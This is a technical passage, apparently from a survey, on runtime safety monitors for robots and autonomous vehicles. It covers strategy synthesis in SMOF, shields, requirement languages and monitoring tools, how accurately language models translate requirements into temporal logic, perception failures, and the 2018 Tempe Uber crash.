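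A safety rule pairs a warning state with the interventions to apply in it, and a full set of rules is a strategy. With one warning state and one intervention, only two strategies are possible. If the monitor does nothing in state 1, the robot can go from 0 to 1 to 2. If the monitor brakes in state 1, the robot can no longer move to state 2 and can only stay within the margin or slow down, so braking is the only safe strategy.

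In a model with several variables, the states are all the combinations of the variables' ranges. As a cautious default, the model allows every transition, and the engineer deletes the physically impossible ones. If the engineer leaves in an impossible transition, the program may fail to find a strategy, and someone will investigate. Deleting a transition that can happen is more dangerous, because the program may then accept a strategy that doesn't block it, and the result will look normal.

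### Safety and permissiveness

Braking all the time would be safe too, so the program also checks permissiveness, the degree to which the robot can still reach the states it needs for its work.

SMOF expresses both properties in computation tree logic (CTL). A CTL formula covers all the traces that could branch off from a state, whereas an STL formula covers a single trace, so CTL can express that the robot *could* still do something, even if it never does. CTL operators combine two letters. The first is A ("on every path") or E ("on at least one path"), and the second can be G ("in every state") or F ("eventually").

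The safety property is:

AG(¬cata)

On every path, no state is catastrophic. The permissiveness property is:

AG(EF(s)), for every non-catastrophic state s

The robot can reach s from any state it can get into. Masson calls this universal permissiveness. In the speed example, the robot must always be able to get back to state 0 and to state 1. Braking in the margin satisfies both requirements, because the robot can slow down and then speed up again. If the brakes were always on, the robot could never reach state 1.

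Engineers can also choose a weaker property, EF(s), which Masson calls simple permissiveness. It requires only that the robot can reach s from its initial state, so the monitor's reaction may be irreversible, such as an emergency stop that only a person can release.

Neither property limits how long anything takes. A robot would satisfy AG(EF(s)) even if the monitor stopped it every few metres, as long as it could always start again. The check therefore rules out monitors that make a robot useless, but measuring how much working time a robot loses to a monitor requires simulations or trials.

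The program searches for a strategy by assigning interventions to one warning state after another, and it abandons a partial strategy when it does not look worth continuing. It has thorough search modes and a fast one that may miss solutions. If a thorough search finds nothing, no solution exists for that model.

### When no strategy satisfies both properties

Masson discusses six invariants from the airport robot and the KUKA factory robot. The initial model had no satisfactory strategy for four of them. According to LAAS-CNRS, this is often because universal permissiveness is very demanding. The engineer can then add a sensor or an intervention, or relax one of the two properties.

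The monitor can keep the airport robot out of the prohibited zone only by bringing it to a full stop. The model has three distances (far from the zone, near it and inside it) and two speeds (stopped and moving). Stopping the robot when it gets near the zone fails the permissiveness check. A stopped robot near the zone is still in a warning state, because it could start moving and enter the zone in one step, so the monitor has to keep it stopped and the robot can never leave.

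The engineers switched to simple permissiveness, which accepts this strategy. An operator has to move the robot and restart it, which Masson considers reasonable because a controller that has driven the robot so close to a prohibited zone may well be faulty.

A full stop doesn't cause this problem when the danger can go away by itself. A robot that stops because it has lost communication can continue when the connection returns, and one that stops for a pedestrian can continue once the pedestrian walks on.

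The KUKA robot must not have its arm extended at or above a maximum speed. At first, its monitor could only brake. Braking could not stop the arm from extending later, so the monitor had to brake whenever the speed entered the margin just below the maximum, even with the arm folded. This prevented the robot from ever driving fast with its arm folded, although doing so is harmless.

The engineers added a lock that keeps a folded arm from extending. The program then found one strategy:

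| Speed | Arm folded | Arm extended |
|---|---|---|
| Below the margin | Do nothing | Do nothing |
| Within the margin | Lock the arm | Brake |
| At or above the maximum | Lock the arm | Catastrophic state |

The monitor brakes only if the arm is already out, so the robot can reach every harmless combination. However, a lock costs money because it requires either a new actuator or work to make an existing one reliable enough.

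For the rule against tilting an open box of parts, the KUKA monitor's first version had no safe strategy, even without a permissiveness requirement. The engineers first excluded the storage area from the rule, but the gripper lock made this unnecessary. With the lock, the program found a single strategy, in which the monitor stops the arm from rotating further if it is holding a box and keeps the gripper from closing on a box if the arm is already tilted.

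### Finding out what a strategy prevents

Checking only for simple permissiveness can miss how much a strategy restricts the system. A strategy that permanently cuts off one unimportant state passes, but so does one that cuts off nearly every state after the first intervention. An engineer can see the difference in a diagram if the model has only a handful of states, but needs software for larger models.

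Masson wrote a diagnostic program that checks the permissiveness property for each state separately. For every state that the robot can lose access to, it identifies the intervention responsible and the warning state in which that intervention is applied. For the prohibited zone, it reports that once the monitor stops the robot near the zone, the robot can't get away from the zone or move near it. For the arm with only a brake, the only unreachable state it reports is driving at or above the maximum speed with the arm folded.

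The engineer can then ask whether the robot needs that state. The KUKA robot has to drive slowly, drive at cruising speed, and fold and extend its arm. Its cruising speed is below the margin, so it can do all of this without reaching its maximum speed. Masson therefore lets engineers list the functions the robot needs, and the program requires only that the robot can always return to at least one state that serves each function. With this list, braking alone becomes an acceptable strategy for the arm. It needs no lock and never interferes with the arm's use.

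An earlier paper from the same laboratory, *Online Safety Monitoring Using Safety Modes*, also links permissiveness to the robot's tasks. It divides them into safety modes and specifies what is permissible in each.

An engineer has to know the robot's job to decide which states the robot must be able to reach. Requiring access to all safe states and ignoring the warning states would work for a speed limit, since robots rarely need to drive just below their maximum speed. It would not work for the airport robot, which has to pass its sensor just above the lamps, a warning state in the collision model.

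If the robot does need the missing states, it may need a new intervention. Masson proposes deriving candidates from the model, beginning with an ideal intervention that removes only the transition to a catastrophic state. For the KUKA arm, the ideal intervention would prevent high speed and an extended arm from occurring together but allow either one separately. That would require a complex control function that would be hard to trust. The method therefore splits the ideal intervention into simple ones that each act on one variable, such as preventing the speed from rising or the arm from extending. An engineer then removes any that are impossible to build.

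When Masson worked through this method by hand, it produced the same arm lock that the engineers had come up with. For the tilted box, it produced eight strategies, and adding preconditions for the arm's inertia reduced them to two. One was the strategy the engineers already had. The other opened the gripper when the arm began to tilt, so the robot would avoid holding a tilted box by dropping it. Masson did not build a tool for the method, and the example suggests that an engineer would need to review its output carefully.

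### Measuring the lamps

If the airport robot's monitor could only trigger a full stop, it could prevent collisions, but the robot could not measure lamps. It would stop at the first one, and because lamps don't move, it would never start again. The diagnostic program confirms this, reporting that the robot can never move while a lamp is under its sensor arm.

The robot had to be able to keep working in a warning state without getting closer to a collision. Several rounds of discussion with Sterela's engineers led to an intervention that prevents the robot from steering further right, towards the lamps. This works only for stationary obstacles, so the monitor restricts steering for low obstacles and stops the robot completely for tall ones, such as people. It applies the steering restriction continuously while the robot is measuring lamps, so an intervention does not always mean that something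 has gone wrong.

The program found this strategy in the simplified, single-point collision model, which has 16 warning states. The more realistic model, with five zones, has 94. In each warning state, the monitor can apply neither intervention, either one, or both, so there are about 4 billion possible strategies for the simplified model and about 4 × 10⁵⁶ for the realistic one.

A thorough search of the realistic model did not finish in a reasonable time. The fast search took four minutes and found no solution, although one existed. According to Masson, the fast search can discard every valid strategy when an intervention's precondition depends on the previous state, as the full stop's does.

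The engineers then wrote a strategy by hand, based on the one for the simplified model. The robot stops if any zone contains a tall obstacle or one of unknown height, and the monitor restricts its steering if there are only low obstacles in either of two zones on the lamp side. NuSMV confirmed that this strategy was safe and universally permissive. Checking one strategy is much easier than searching through 10⁵⁶ of them, so a model checker can still be useful when automatic synthesis fails. But someone has to write the strategy first, and the check does not show whether a less restrictive one exists.

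In some states, the strategy needs both interventions at once. If a person is in front of the robot and a lamp is beside it, the monitor has to restrict the steering as well as stop the robot, because the lamp may be closer than the stopping distance.

A large model also makes the rules hard to read. For the strategy that used only a full stop, the program's output listed 82 warning states one by one. Masson used the logic solver z3 to reduce this list to a formula with seven conditions, which a person could realistically review.

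### Checking for conflicts between rules

SMOF handles each invariant separately to keep the models small, so two strategies that are each correct could still conflict. Masson's example is a car that must brake when it is too close to the car in front and speed up when the car behind is too close. In heavy traffic, both rules could apply at once.

To find such conflicts, the engineer combines the models, which takes some work when they divide the same variable into different ranges. The airport robot's speed model has three ranges: below the margin, within it, and at or above the maximum. Its collision model only distinguishes stopped from moving. The combined variable has four ranges: stopped, moving below the margin, within the margin, and at or above the maximum. In the combined model, an intervention triggered by one strategy affects every invariant that involves it.

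The model checker can easily detect direct contradictions, such as two interventions that raise and lower the same variable. The engineer has to list other incompatible pairs. For each pair i and j, the model checker tests:

AG ¬(i ∧ j)

The monitor therefore never applies both at once. The model checker also repeats the permissiveness check, because one rule may stop the robot from reaching states that it needs under another. This step is necessary because a strategy that satisfies one rule can conflict with another. For example, the box-dropping strategy satisfies the rule against tilting a box but would conflict with a rule against dropping one.

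The rules for the airport robot's four invariants passed the check. This is encouraging but not very surprising, since the monitor can only slow the robot, stop it or restrict its steering. If it could also accelerate or swerve, its rules could conflict in more ways. The check could also miss physical conflicts that the models leave out. For example, braking hard while turning sharply might tip over a tall robot, but the model checker would accept this combination unless someone had listed it as a conflict.

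### When stopping is dangerous

Shutting a robot down can make an accident worse. Masson cites Malm and colleagues (2010), who found that most accidents between people and robots involved crushing someone against an object. If the robot stops at that point, the person stays trapped.

A proof of AG(¬cata) might not reveal this problem. The airport robot's collision model counts contact as catastrophic only while the robot is moving, so it classifies a person pinned against a wall by a stationary robot as safe. That assumption is reasonable on an open runway but poor in a narrow corridor, where the engineer would need another invariant for trapped people and an intervention that frees them, such as reversing slowly.

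Stopping is also a poor reaction for a car in a busy lane. Masson and researchers at KTH in Stockholm worked on an intervention that selects a path from a precomputed set and drives an autonomous vehicle to a safe place, usually outside the lane. This intervention may not find a suitable path, so the researchers combined it with two others. The vehicle can slow down, which makes a path more likely to exist, and if there is still no safe path, it makes an emergency stop.

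A planned stop like this is better for traffic but harder to guarantee. Such functions typically run on the main control computer, so a fault there could disable them along with the controller. An emergency stop is crude, but it can run on simple, separate hardware. Masson suggests that a future version of SMOF could give each intervention a cost and a probability of success, then look for the lowest-cost strategy that tries less disruptive reactions first and keeps a guaranteed one as a last resort.

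### Shields

Researchers in formal methods have developed a similar monitor called a shield, which blocks or corrects a controller's actions. *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* describes shields for hardware, which correct an output only when a violation is imminent. To keep the computation manageable, engineers build them from a few critical safety properties instead of the system's whole specification.

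Researchers often construct a shield by solving a safety game. One player tries to keep the system safe, while the other controls everything the shield doesn't and makes the worst possible moves. An algorithm finds all the states from which the first player can keep the system safe forever. The shield then allows any action that is certain to keep the system in these states. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) describes a classical shield as disabling exactly those actions that could force the system into an unsafe state in the future.

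Near a prohibited zone, the SMOF monitor can only bring the airport robot to a full stop, so the robot gets stuck. A shield could block just the commands that would take the robot into the zone and let it drive away. But the shield would have to intercept each command and would need a model of what the command does, whereas the SMOF monitor needs only the distance to the zone and a brake.

They also define permissiveness differently. A maximally permissive shield forbids as few actions as possible, but the robot may still be unable to finish its job, for example if the only route to the lamps crosses a prohibited zone. Checking SMOF's property AG(EF(s)) would reveal this problem, but not how many harmless actions the monitor blocks along the way.

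Cano and colleagues extend shields to limits on how quickly something changes. If the system's state is its position, a limit on speed (order 1) depends on one earlier position and a limit on acceleration (order 2) depends on two. They prove that a shield for a limit of order k has to store k past states. SMOF's rules compare current values with thresholds, so an engineer who wanted to limit acceleration would have to add it as a separate observation.

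Solving games can take a lot of computation. Masson reports that the laboratory tried game theory for SMOF in 2015 and abandoned it because it performed poorly. Cano and colleagues reduce the computation by building the shield in stages, so the algorithm does not explore large regions already known to be unsafe.

AI agents that use software tools also face a trade-off between safety and usefulness. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) proves that a shield that always halts the agent meets any limit on risk, provided that the agent starts in a safe state. Since that shield is useless, the paper's algorithm starts with a less restrictive one and forbids one action at a time. At each step, it chooses the action whose removal adds the most safety relative to the autonomy lost, and it stops when the risk is low enough.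 The result always meets the limit but may not be the least restrictive shield possible. Minimising the number of forbidden actions would not work well, because the solution with the fewest would confine the agent to its starting point. Such a strategy would violate SMOF's universal permissiveness, since it makes most states unreachable.

*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) studies shields for Markov decision processes, which are models where actions have random outcomes. If the acceptable probability of an accident is zero, a shield can make every controller safe without restricting any that was already safe. If the limit is above zero, this is not always possible, which the paper proves with a five-state example.

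For example, suppose a robot has an equal chance of being in corridor A or corridor B, each with a shortcut that carries a 1% risk of an accident. The risk limit for the whole mission is 0.5%. A controller that takes the shortcut in only one of the corridors has a total risk of 0.5%, which is acceptable, but one that takes it in both has a risk of 1%, which is too high. When the robot takes the shortcut in corridor A, the shield has no information about what the controller would have done in corridor B. If the shield blocks the shortcut, it interferes with a safe controller. If it allows the shortcut in both corridors, it lets an unsafe controller through.

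The same difficulty could arise with interventions that sometimes fail, such as the planned stop for the autonomous vehicle. If an emergency stop that always works is available as a last resort, the acceptable probability of a catastrophic state can stay at zero and this conflict does not arise.

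## Formalising requirements with structured English and language models

Writing a formula such as ¬(communication lost ∧ robot moving) requires knowing both the robot and some logic. Many engineers who write requirements know the robot but not the logic. They can write in a restricted English that software translates by fixed rules, or they can write as usual and have a language model produce the formula. Restricted English takes some learning, but each sentence has one documented meaning. A language model accepts any sentence, but if the sentence is ambiguous, the model may return a formula for the wrong meaning.

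### One requirement through FRET, Ogma and Copilot

NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool, or FRET, uses a restricted English known as FRETish. The airport robot can serve as an example. Its operator has to be able to find it, so it must not keep moving without communication. Suppose the engineers decide that it must be stationary once it has been out of contact for 3 seconds. In FRETish, they could write:

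*In mission mode whenever silence > 3 the robot shall immediately satisfy speed < 0.05*

Here "silence" is the number of seconds since the last message from the operator's tablet, and speed is in metres per second. The limit is 0.05 because a speed sensor rarely reads exactly zero. The sentence has five fields:

| Field | In this requirement | If the author leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | In mission mode | The requirement applies in every mode |
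| Condition | Whenever silence > 3 | The requirement applies unconditionally |
| Component | The robot | Not allowed |
| Timing | Immediately | FRET assumes "eventually" |
| Response | Satisfy speed < 0.05 | Not allowed |

Small changes in wording can change what a requirement means. With "when" instead of "whenever", FRET would apply the requirement only at the moment the condition becomes true. The robot would have to be stationary as the silence passed 3 seconds, but it could drive off a second later, still out of contact. Without "immediately", the robot could meet the requirement by stopping at the end of its shift. FRET shows the author an explanation and a diagram of each requirement, which help only if someone reads them.

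FRET then fills in a template for this combination of fields. According to Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, it produces formulas in metric temporal logic, which puts time limits on the operators as STL does. One version refers to the future and goes to the model checker NuSMV. The other refers only to the past, which suits a monitor, since a monitor has no future data. For the robot, the result is equivalent to:

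□ ( mission mode ∧ silence > 3 → speed < 0.05 )

Next, the engineer links each name to a variable in the robot's software. Ogma, another NASA tool, uses the formula and the variables to generate a monitor in Copilot, a language that treats every signal as a stream of values. Copilot's compiler turns the monitor into a C program. At each step, the program reads the three variables, evaluates the formula and calls a handler function if the formula is false. The program uses a fixed amount of memory and a bounded number of operations per step. The engineer writes the handler and chooses how the robot should react.

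This monitor would call the handler only after the robot had broken the rule. In the threshold example, the robot needs 1.7 seconds to stop, so the engineers need a second requirement to brake after 1.3 seconds of silence. FRET translates whatever number they enter, without checking that it leaves the robot enough time to stop.

Once a requirement is written in FRETish, the remaining translation is automatic, and engineers can check the translation method once for all requirements. NASA's drone monitors at Langley were written in Copilot, and the proof supporting them covered the translation from Copilot to C. No such proof can show that a written requirement matches what the engineers meant.

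### What monitoring tools guarantee about memory and time

A monitor provides no protection if it runs out of memory during a mission. RTLola, a monitoring language that Schwenger (2020) describes in *Monitoring Cyber-Physical Systems*, prevents this by excluding some requirements, such as "every request must be granted within one second". To check this requirement exactly, a monitor has to store the arrival time of each request, and there is no limit on how many can arrive in a second. Metric temporal logic can express the requirement, but the monitor's memory use then grows with the number of requests. In RTLola, the engineer has to write an approximation that needs constant memory.

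Under the robot's silence rule, a monitor that runs only when a message arrives would never detect that messages had stopped. RTLola can instead evaluate a stream at a fixed rate, such as ten times a second, and count the messages in the last 3 seconds. It divides those 3 seconds into 30 slots and stores one number for each. At 4 bytes per number, this takes 120 bytes, however many messages arrive. However, the monitor may detect the silence up to a tenth of a second late.

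At slower rates, the approximation can miss a violation altogether. Schwenger's example is a barometer that must deliver between 9 and 11 readings per second, which the monitor counts once a second. Suppose 3 readings arrive in the first half of one second and 7 in the last half, then 7 in the first half of the next second and 3 in the last. The monitor counts 10 each time, but the one-second window from midpoint to midpoint contains 14.

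RTLola also requires the engineer to consider signals that arrive at different times. By default, it evaluates an expression with two inputs only when both have a new value. If the robot's speed and silence readings never arrived together, a rule that combined them would never run. The engineer can set RTLola to use the latest value of each, but must then supply a default for when there isn't one yet.

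A monitor's running time is harder to guarantee than its memory use, because it depends on the hardware. RTLola's analysis determines which streams each event will update and how many the monitor can compute in parallel. Engineers can use this to bound the running time once they have chosen a processor.

RTAMT, Yamaguchi and colleagues' tool for calculating robustness, accepts STL formulas about the future and rewrites them to refer to the past. For example, if a request signal of at least 3 must lead to a grant signal of at least 3 within 5 time units, RTAMT checks whether a request 5 units ago has had a grant since. The verdict comes 5 units after the moment it concerns, whereas a formula written with past operators can be evaluated immediately.

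With regular sampling, such a formula covers a fixed number of samples, so its memory needs are predictable. RTAMT can also treat time as continuous. In that case, Yamaguchi and colleagues do not limit how often a signal may change, so the number of values to store has no obvious limit either. RTAMT is a Python library that connects to the robot software ROS and to Simulink, which makes it convenient for trying out requirements. However, Python does not guarantee a maximum time per step, so it is probably unsuitable for the code that triggers the brakes.

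### LeanSafeHRC: a monitor written and proved in Lean

Lean is both a programming language and a proof checker, so an engineer can write a monitor in it and prove theorems about the same code. Rashid (2026) does this in *LeanSafeHRC* for a robot that works beside people. The monitor takes the distance to the person, the robot's speed, the contact force and an emergency signal, and compares them with four thresholds. It assigns one of four risk levels, each with its own action: continue, slow down, make a protective stop or make an emergency stop.

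Rashid proves that the monitor never takes an action that its policy forbids at the current risk level, and that it lets the robot continue only when the risk level is "safe". Rashid also proves that it always chooses the mildest action allowed. In seven test scenarios, the monitor responded as intended. For instance, excessive force led to a protective stop even when the distance was safe.

These are useful guarantees against programming errors, but the theorems follow fairly directly from the table that matches risks to actions. They hold for every choice of thresholds, even if somebody sets the stopping distance to zero or swaps it with the warning distance, which is supposed to be larger. Rashid leaves the choice of thresholds to whoever uses the framework.

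The proof also does not cover how sensor readings reach the monitor or how the situation changes over time, since the monitor evaluates each state separately. Without a model of the robot's movement, no theorem shows that a protective stop happens soon enough to prevent a collision. SMOF's model checking addresses that question, at least for a simplified robot. Rashid has not yet connected the monitor to a physical robot or live sensors.

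### How well language models translate requirements

A translation can fail at three levels. The formula may not be valid syntax, it may be valid but mean something else, or it may have the right structure but refer to the wrong variables.

Getting language models to write syntactically valid formulas is a nearly solved problem. *LTLGUARD* (Andresel, Mateis and colleagues, 2026) uses small models that a company can run on its own computers. It restricts the model's output to text that fits the grammar, shows the model similar examples and returns any parsing errors to it. On 70 requirements, this raised Mistral-7B's share of valid formulas from 10% to 92.8%. Only 38.5% had the right meaning, though, so parsing successfully is little evidence that a formula is correct.

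Grounding means linking words to a system's actual variables. Many studies skip it and score a translation as correct if it has the form "eventually *p*, and after that *q*", without checking what *p* and *q* stand for. *GinSign* (English, Walker and colleagues, 2025) reports that on warehouse commands, an earlier system, Lang2LTL, got the logical structure right 100% of the time, but got both the structure and the variables right only 38.8% of the time. People use different names for the same thing, so a translator has to map "bookbag" to *backpack* and "shipping" to *loading_dock*.

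GinSign raised the combined score to 95.0%. A small classifier first picks an action from the system's list and then picks objects of the type that the action needs. It can't output a variable that isn't on the list, but it always picks something, so it will choose a wrong signal if the right one is missing. GinSign also does not handle numbers or time limits yet, and most monitors need both.

Models vary widely in how often their formulas capture a requirement's meaning. Newcomb and Ochoa gave six general-purpose models 15 requirements from real software documents, five times each, and checked all 450 formulas by hand. GPT 5.2 was right 83% of the time and GPT 5-mini 63%. Long requirements were not necessarily the hardest. All six models were right every time on a long one about retrying a failed connection until one of several things happened, because its wording followed the structure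 of the formula.

The worst result, 17% on average, was for a short requirement that allows manual override except under two conditions. The models tended to write the implication backwards. A typical formula meant "if neither condition holds, override is permitted". That formula is true whenever either condition holds, even if the system permits override, so a monitor would never report a forbidden override. The formula should mean "if override is permitted, neither condition holds".

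STL adds numbers and units. *ReasonSTL* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a test in which 73% of the requirements need calculation, such as converting 10,000 feet to 3,048 metres. Claude Opus 4.7 matched the reference formula in 26% of the English cases. When people checked 100 of these cases and accepted any formula with the right meaning, it scored 53%. The paper's own system, a small model with unit-conversion tools, also scored 53%.

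Ye and Yin (2026), in *Feedback Makes Perfect*, report much higher first-attempt scores, up to 89%, on 500 requirements for cars, drones, warehouse vehicles and smart homes. The two results are hard to compare because Ye and Yin used different requirements and used a language model as the judge.

The tests themselves are flawed. In *NEUROSTAR*, Saha, Woodlief and colleagues (2026) examined four standard test collections and found that 76% of the test cases in one were exact copies of training cases. After they removed ambiguous sentences, their system got 96% of a set of robot instructions right.

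| Study | Task | System | Judged by | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb and Ochoa | 15 requirements from real documents | Six general-purpose models | People | 63–83% |
| English and colleagues | Warehouse commands, with variables | GinSign | Logical equivalence | 95% |
| Ye and colleagues | 100 requirements with units and times | Claude Opus 4.7 | People | 53% |
| Ye and Yin | 500 engineering requirements | Four stronger Qwen models | A language model | 81–89% |
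| Saha and colleagues | Unambiguous robot instructions | NeuroStar | Logical equivalence | 96% |

Models released since most of these tests may do better, though Qwen3.8-Max did no better than Qwen3.7-Max in Ye and Yin's test. Ye and Yin argue that a better translator cannot recover a time limit or trigger that the requirement's author never wrote down.

### How a fluent translation can be wrong

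Suppose an engineer asks a model to translate "When contact is lost, the robot must stop within 3 seconds". What the engineer wants is the FRET requirement, that the robot is stationary whenever the silence has lasted more than 3 seconds. Each of these formulas looks plausible:

| Formula | What went wrong | What the robot could do |
|---|---|---|
| lost → ◇₀₋₃ stopped | "When" became "once". Without □, the formula covers only the first moment of the mission | Ignore every later loss of contact |
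| □ ( lost → ◇ stopped ) | The time limit is missing | Stop ten minutes later |
| □ ( lost → ◇₀₋₃ stopped ) | "When" became "whenever", and "stop" became "be stopped at some point" | Halt for an instant every 3 seconds and otherwise keep driving |
| □ ( operator unaware → stopped ) | The model invented a signal | Anything, because the monitor cannot evaluate the formula |

The third formula is the most dangerous because many people would approve it. It also requires a stop even if contact returns after half a second, which is too strict.

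The invented signal is arguably closer to the original objective, that the operator must know where the robot is. The software won't compile until someone defines "operator unaware", which at least exposes the problem. But a programmer may then connect it to whatever is available, such as whether the tablet is switched on.

Real models make similar mistakes. Ye and Yin asked a small model to translate a requirement that a blind "must remain closed for the next 5 minutes", and its formula only required the blind to be closed at *some* point in those 5 minutes. Given four requirements for a delivery robot, the same model changed 15 minutes to 15 seconds and left out three of the requirements. Ye and colleagues note that "rises above" is ambiguous because it can describe the moment a signal crosses a limit or the whole time it stays above it.

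### Checking a translation

The easiest check is to compare every name in the formula with the list of signals the monitor has. Saha and colleagues' system does this automatically and sends the formula back if a name is not on the list. This catches an invented signal but misses a real signal used in the wrong place.

An engineer can check what a specification means against example traces. Schwenger recommends taking logs from tests or simulations, marking the moments when the monitor should raise an alarm, and comparing the marks with the monitor's output. RTLola can interpret a specification directly, at about 1.5 microseconds per event, so engineers can try a correction without waiting the half hour or more that it usually takes to build the monitor in hardware.

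Logs may not contain a trace that separates one formula from another. The third formula above, for example, would pass on any log in which the robot stopped and stayed stopped. NeuroStar instead constructs such traces. Several models each propose a formula, and the software finds short traces that one formula accepts and the others reject. Language models then judge whether the original sentence allows each trace, and the models that proposed the formulas revise them. In one such trace, the robot would stop after ten seconds, which the second formula allows and the third forbids.

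On standard tests, NeuroStar's measured benefit over simple prompting of the same models is modest. It scored about 3 percentage points higher on the two unambiguous sets and slightly lower on one of the ambiguous sets. It may help more with difficult text. Saha and colleagues also applied it to 108 sections of Virginia's driving law, which average 273 words, compared with 9 for the robot instructions. For each of 106 resulting formulas, people looked at one run that broke the formula and judged whether it also broke the law. In 89 cases a majority was sure that it did. A single short example cast doubt on the other 17 formulas. Passing this check is weaker evidence than failing it, because a formula that is right about one run can still be wrong about many others.

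Back-translation turns the formula back into ordinary language so the author can compare it with what they meant. In the blind example, the result was "the blind is closed at some point within the next 300 seconds", which makes the mistake easy to see. Ye and Yin found that automatic judgements based on back-translations agreed with experts in 398 of 400 cases (99.5%), whereas models that compared the sentence directly with the formula agreed at most 94.4% of the time.

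Repeated correction then raised the four stronger models from 81–89% to 98–99%. Most of the gain came from the content of the corrections. Qwen3.8-Max reached 99.5% when told what was wrong, but only 89.9% when told just that it was wrong and should try again. A language model stood in for the author in these tests, but experts later confirmed 629 of the 634 accepted formulas they reviewed.

Real users accepted a formula in 202 of 280 sessions. Acceptance shows that they were satisfied with the back-translation, but the formula could still be wrong. Someone in a hurry could easily accept "whenever contact is lost, the robot is stopped at some point within 3 seconds" without noticing that this allows the robot to start moving again.

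A consistency check looks for contradictions between formulas. Andresel and colleagues tested one on three deliberately contradictory requirements: every request must be granted, no request shall be granted, and some request will be made. Their solver reported a contradiction between the wrong pair because the model had translated "no request shall be granted" as "there are never any requests". The solver's explanation exposed the mistake, though this is a single small example. The check also misses errors that don't cause a contradiction. The first three formulas in the robot table are all wrong, but none contradicts itself or the others.

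FRET's past-time formulas support a stronger check, realizability, which tests whether the component can satisfy all its requirements whatever its inputs are. Suppose the airport robot also had to drive off the runway immediately in an emergency. The two rules are consistent, because an emergency and a lost connection might never coincide, but they are not realizable, because if both happened, the robot would have to drive and stand still at the same time.

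A rule can also pass a test because its condition never came up. If the radio works throughout a trial, the silence rule holds no matter how badly the robot would have reacted to silence. RTAMT can detect this if the engineer marks which signals are inputs and which are outputs. It then calculates how far the outputs could change before the rule would fail, and an infinite result means the trial never tested the robot's reaction.

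Experts still need to review the result, and they make mistakes too. The five experts who wrote Ye and Yin's requirements and formulas raised 123 substantive objections when they reviewed one another's work, and each objection led to a correction or deletion. In *Watchdogs and Oracles*, Ferrando (2025) argues that nobody should accept a language model's specifications without checking them, because a subtle flaw could undermine the guarantees the monitor is meant to provide.

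Example runs may be a better way to review a formula than reading it. Saha and colleagues switched to them because comparing formulas with the text of the driving law was so slow. Careful review is at least feasible for a safety monitor. The airport robot has four main invariants and the KUKA robot's monitor handles seven, so an expert could spend an hour on each, using traces and a back-translation, and finish within a day or so.

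## Why the translation breaks down for learned perception

A monitor that has to protect pedestrians usually gets their positions from a neural network, which may miss one. Ferreira and colleagues illustrate the problem with a car's emergency braking system, which has to stop for a pedestrian but only slow down slightly for a moving vehicle. An engineer could write this rule in terms of laser distances, camera pixels or the output of a neural network, but each option has a serious drawback.

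A rule based on laser distance is easy to write, but it does not distinguish a pedestrian from a van. A car relying on it would have to stop for everything, including the traffic it is following. A factory platform that brakes for pallets loses only some working time, but a car that brakes for every object on a busy road may cause a crash behind it.

A rule on pixels is impossible to write in practice because nobody can specify a pedestrian in pixels. The car needs a neural network for the same reason.

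A rule on the network's output is short and distinguishes pedestrians from vans, but it relies on the component that may be wrong. Accepting only high-scoring detections doesn't solve this, because networks can be wrong with high confidence, and a missed pedestrian has no score. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that engineers have to monitor the perception function itself, whereas traditional monitors often rely on its output without checking it.

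### When the monitor and the controller share a perception model

Suppose a car is driving at 10 m/s, and its network misses a pedestrian 15 metres ahead. The controller does not brake because its object list shows a clear road. The monitor reads the same list, in which the nearest pedestrian is on a corner 80 metres away. With a braking distance of 10 metres, the formula holds with a robustness of 70 metres. A larger safety margin would not help, because the monitor's distance calculation leaves out the missed pedestrian.

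This monitor can still stop a controller that drives towards a pedestrian the network has reported, but it adds no protection against pedestrians the network misses. If the network misses one in 10,000 people in the car's path, both the controller and the monitor miss that person. Adding a separate detector that missed one person in 100 would reduce the rate to one in a million, provided its misses were unrelated to the network's. They are rarely completely unrelated, since heavy rain, for example, can affect a camera and a lidar at the same time.

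Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this point in *Synergistic Simplex*. They represent a car's software as a graph whose arrows show how faults can spread between functions. A monitor that checks the obstacle detector must not use the output of anything upstream of that detector, such as a step that prepares the sensor data, because one fault could then corrupt both. If the monitor is fault-free and doesn't share such an input, a detector fault cannot reach the planner. If it does share one, and both the upstream step and the detector are faulty, the detector fault reaches the planner with probability f₁f₃, where f₁ is the probability that a detector fault spreads to the planner and f₃ is the probability that the upstream fault spreads to the monitor.

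In this design, the network and the monitor both use lidar data, so a lidar fault could affect both. The proof excludes this case by assuming that sensors do not fail.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 that Uber was using to test an automated driving system killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found from the system's data that radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The system tracked her until the crash but never classified her as a pedestrian.

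| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane next to the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
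| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

Whenever the system reclassified the woman, it discarded her previous positions and treated her as a new object, so it could not detect that she was walking steadily across the road. When it classified her as a vehicle or a bicycle for long enough to predict a path, that path ran along the lane, as it would for other traffic.

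The system recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 43 mph and, judging by its recorded speeds, was about 22 metres from the pedestrian. Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 m/s², and at that rate the car needed about 27 metres to stop. Because Uber was worried about false alarms, the system also suppressed braking for one second in any emergency that called for harder braking than this. After that second, the design did not allow maximum braking just to soften the impact. The system sounded an alert and began a plan to slow down gradually, and the car hit her at 39 mph. The operator, who was supposed to intervene, had been streaming a television show. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

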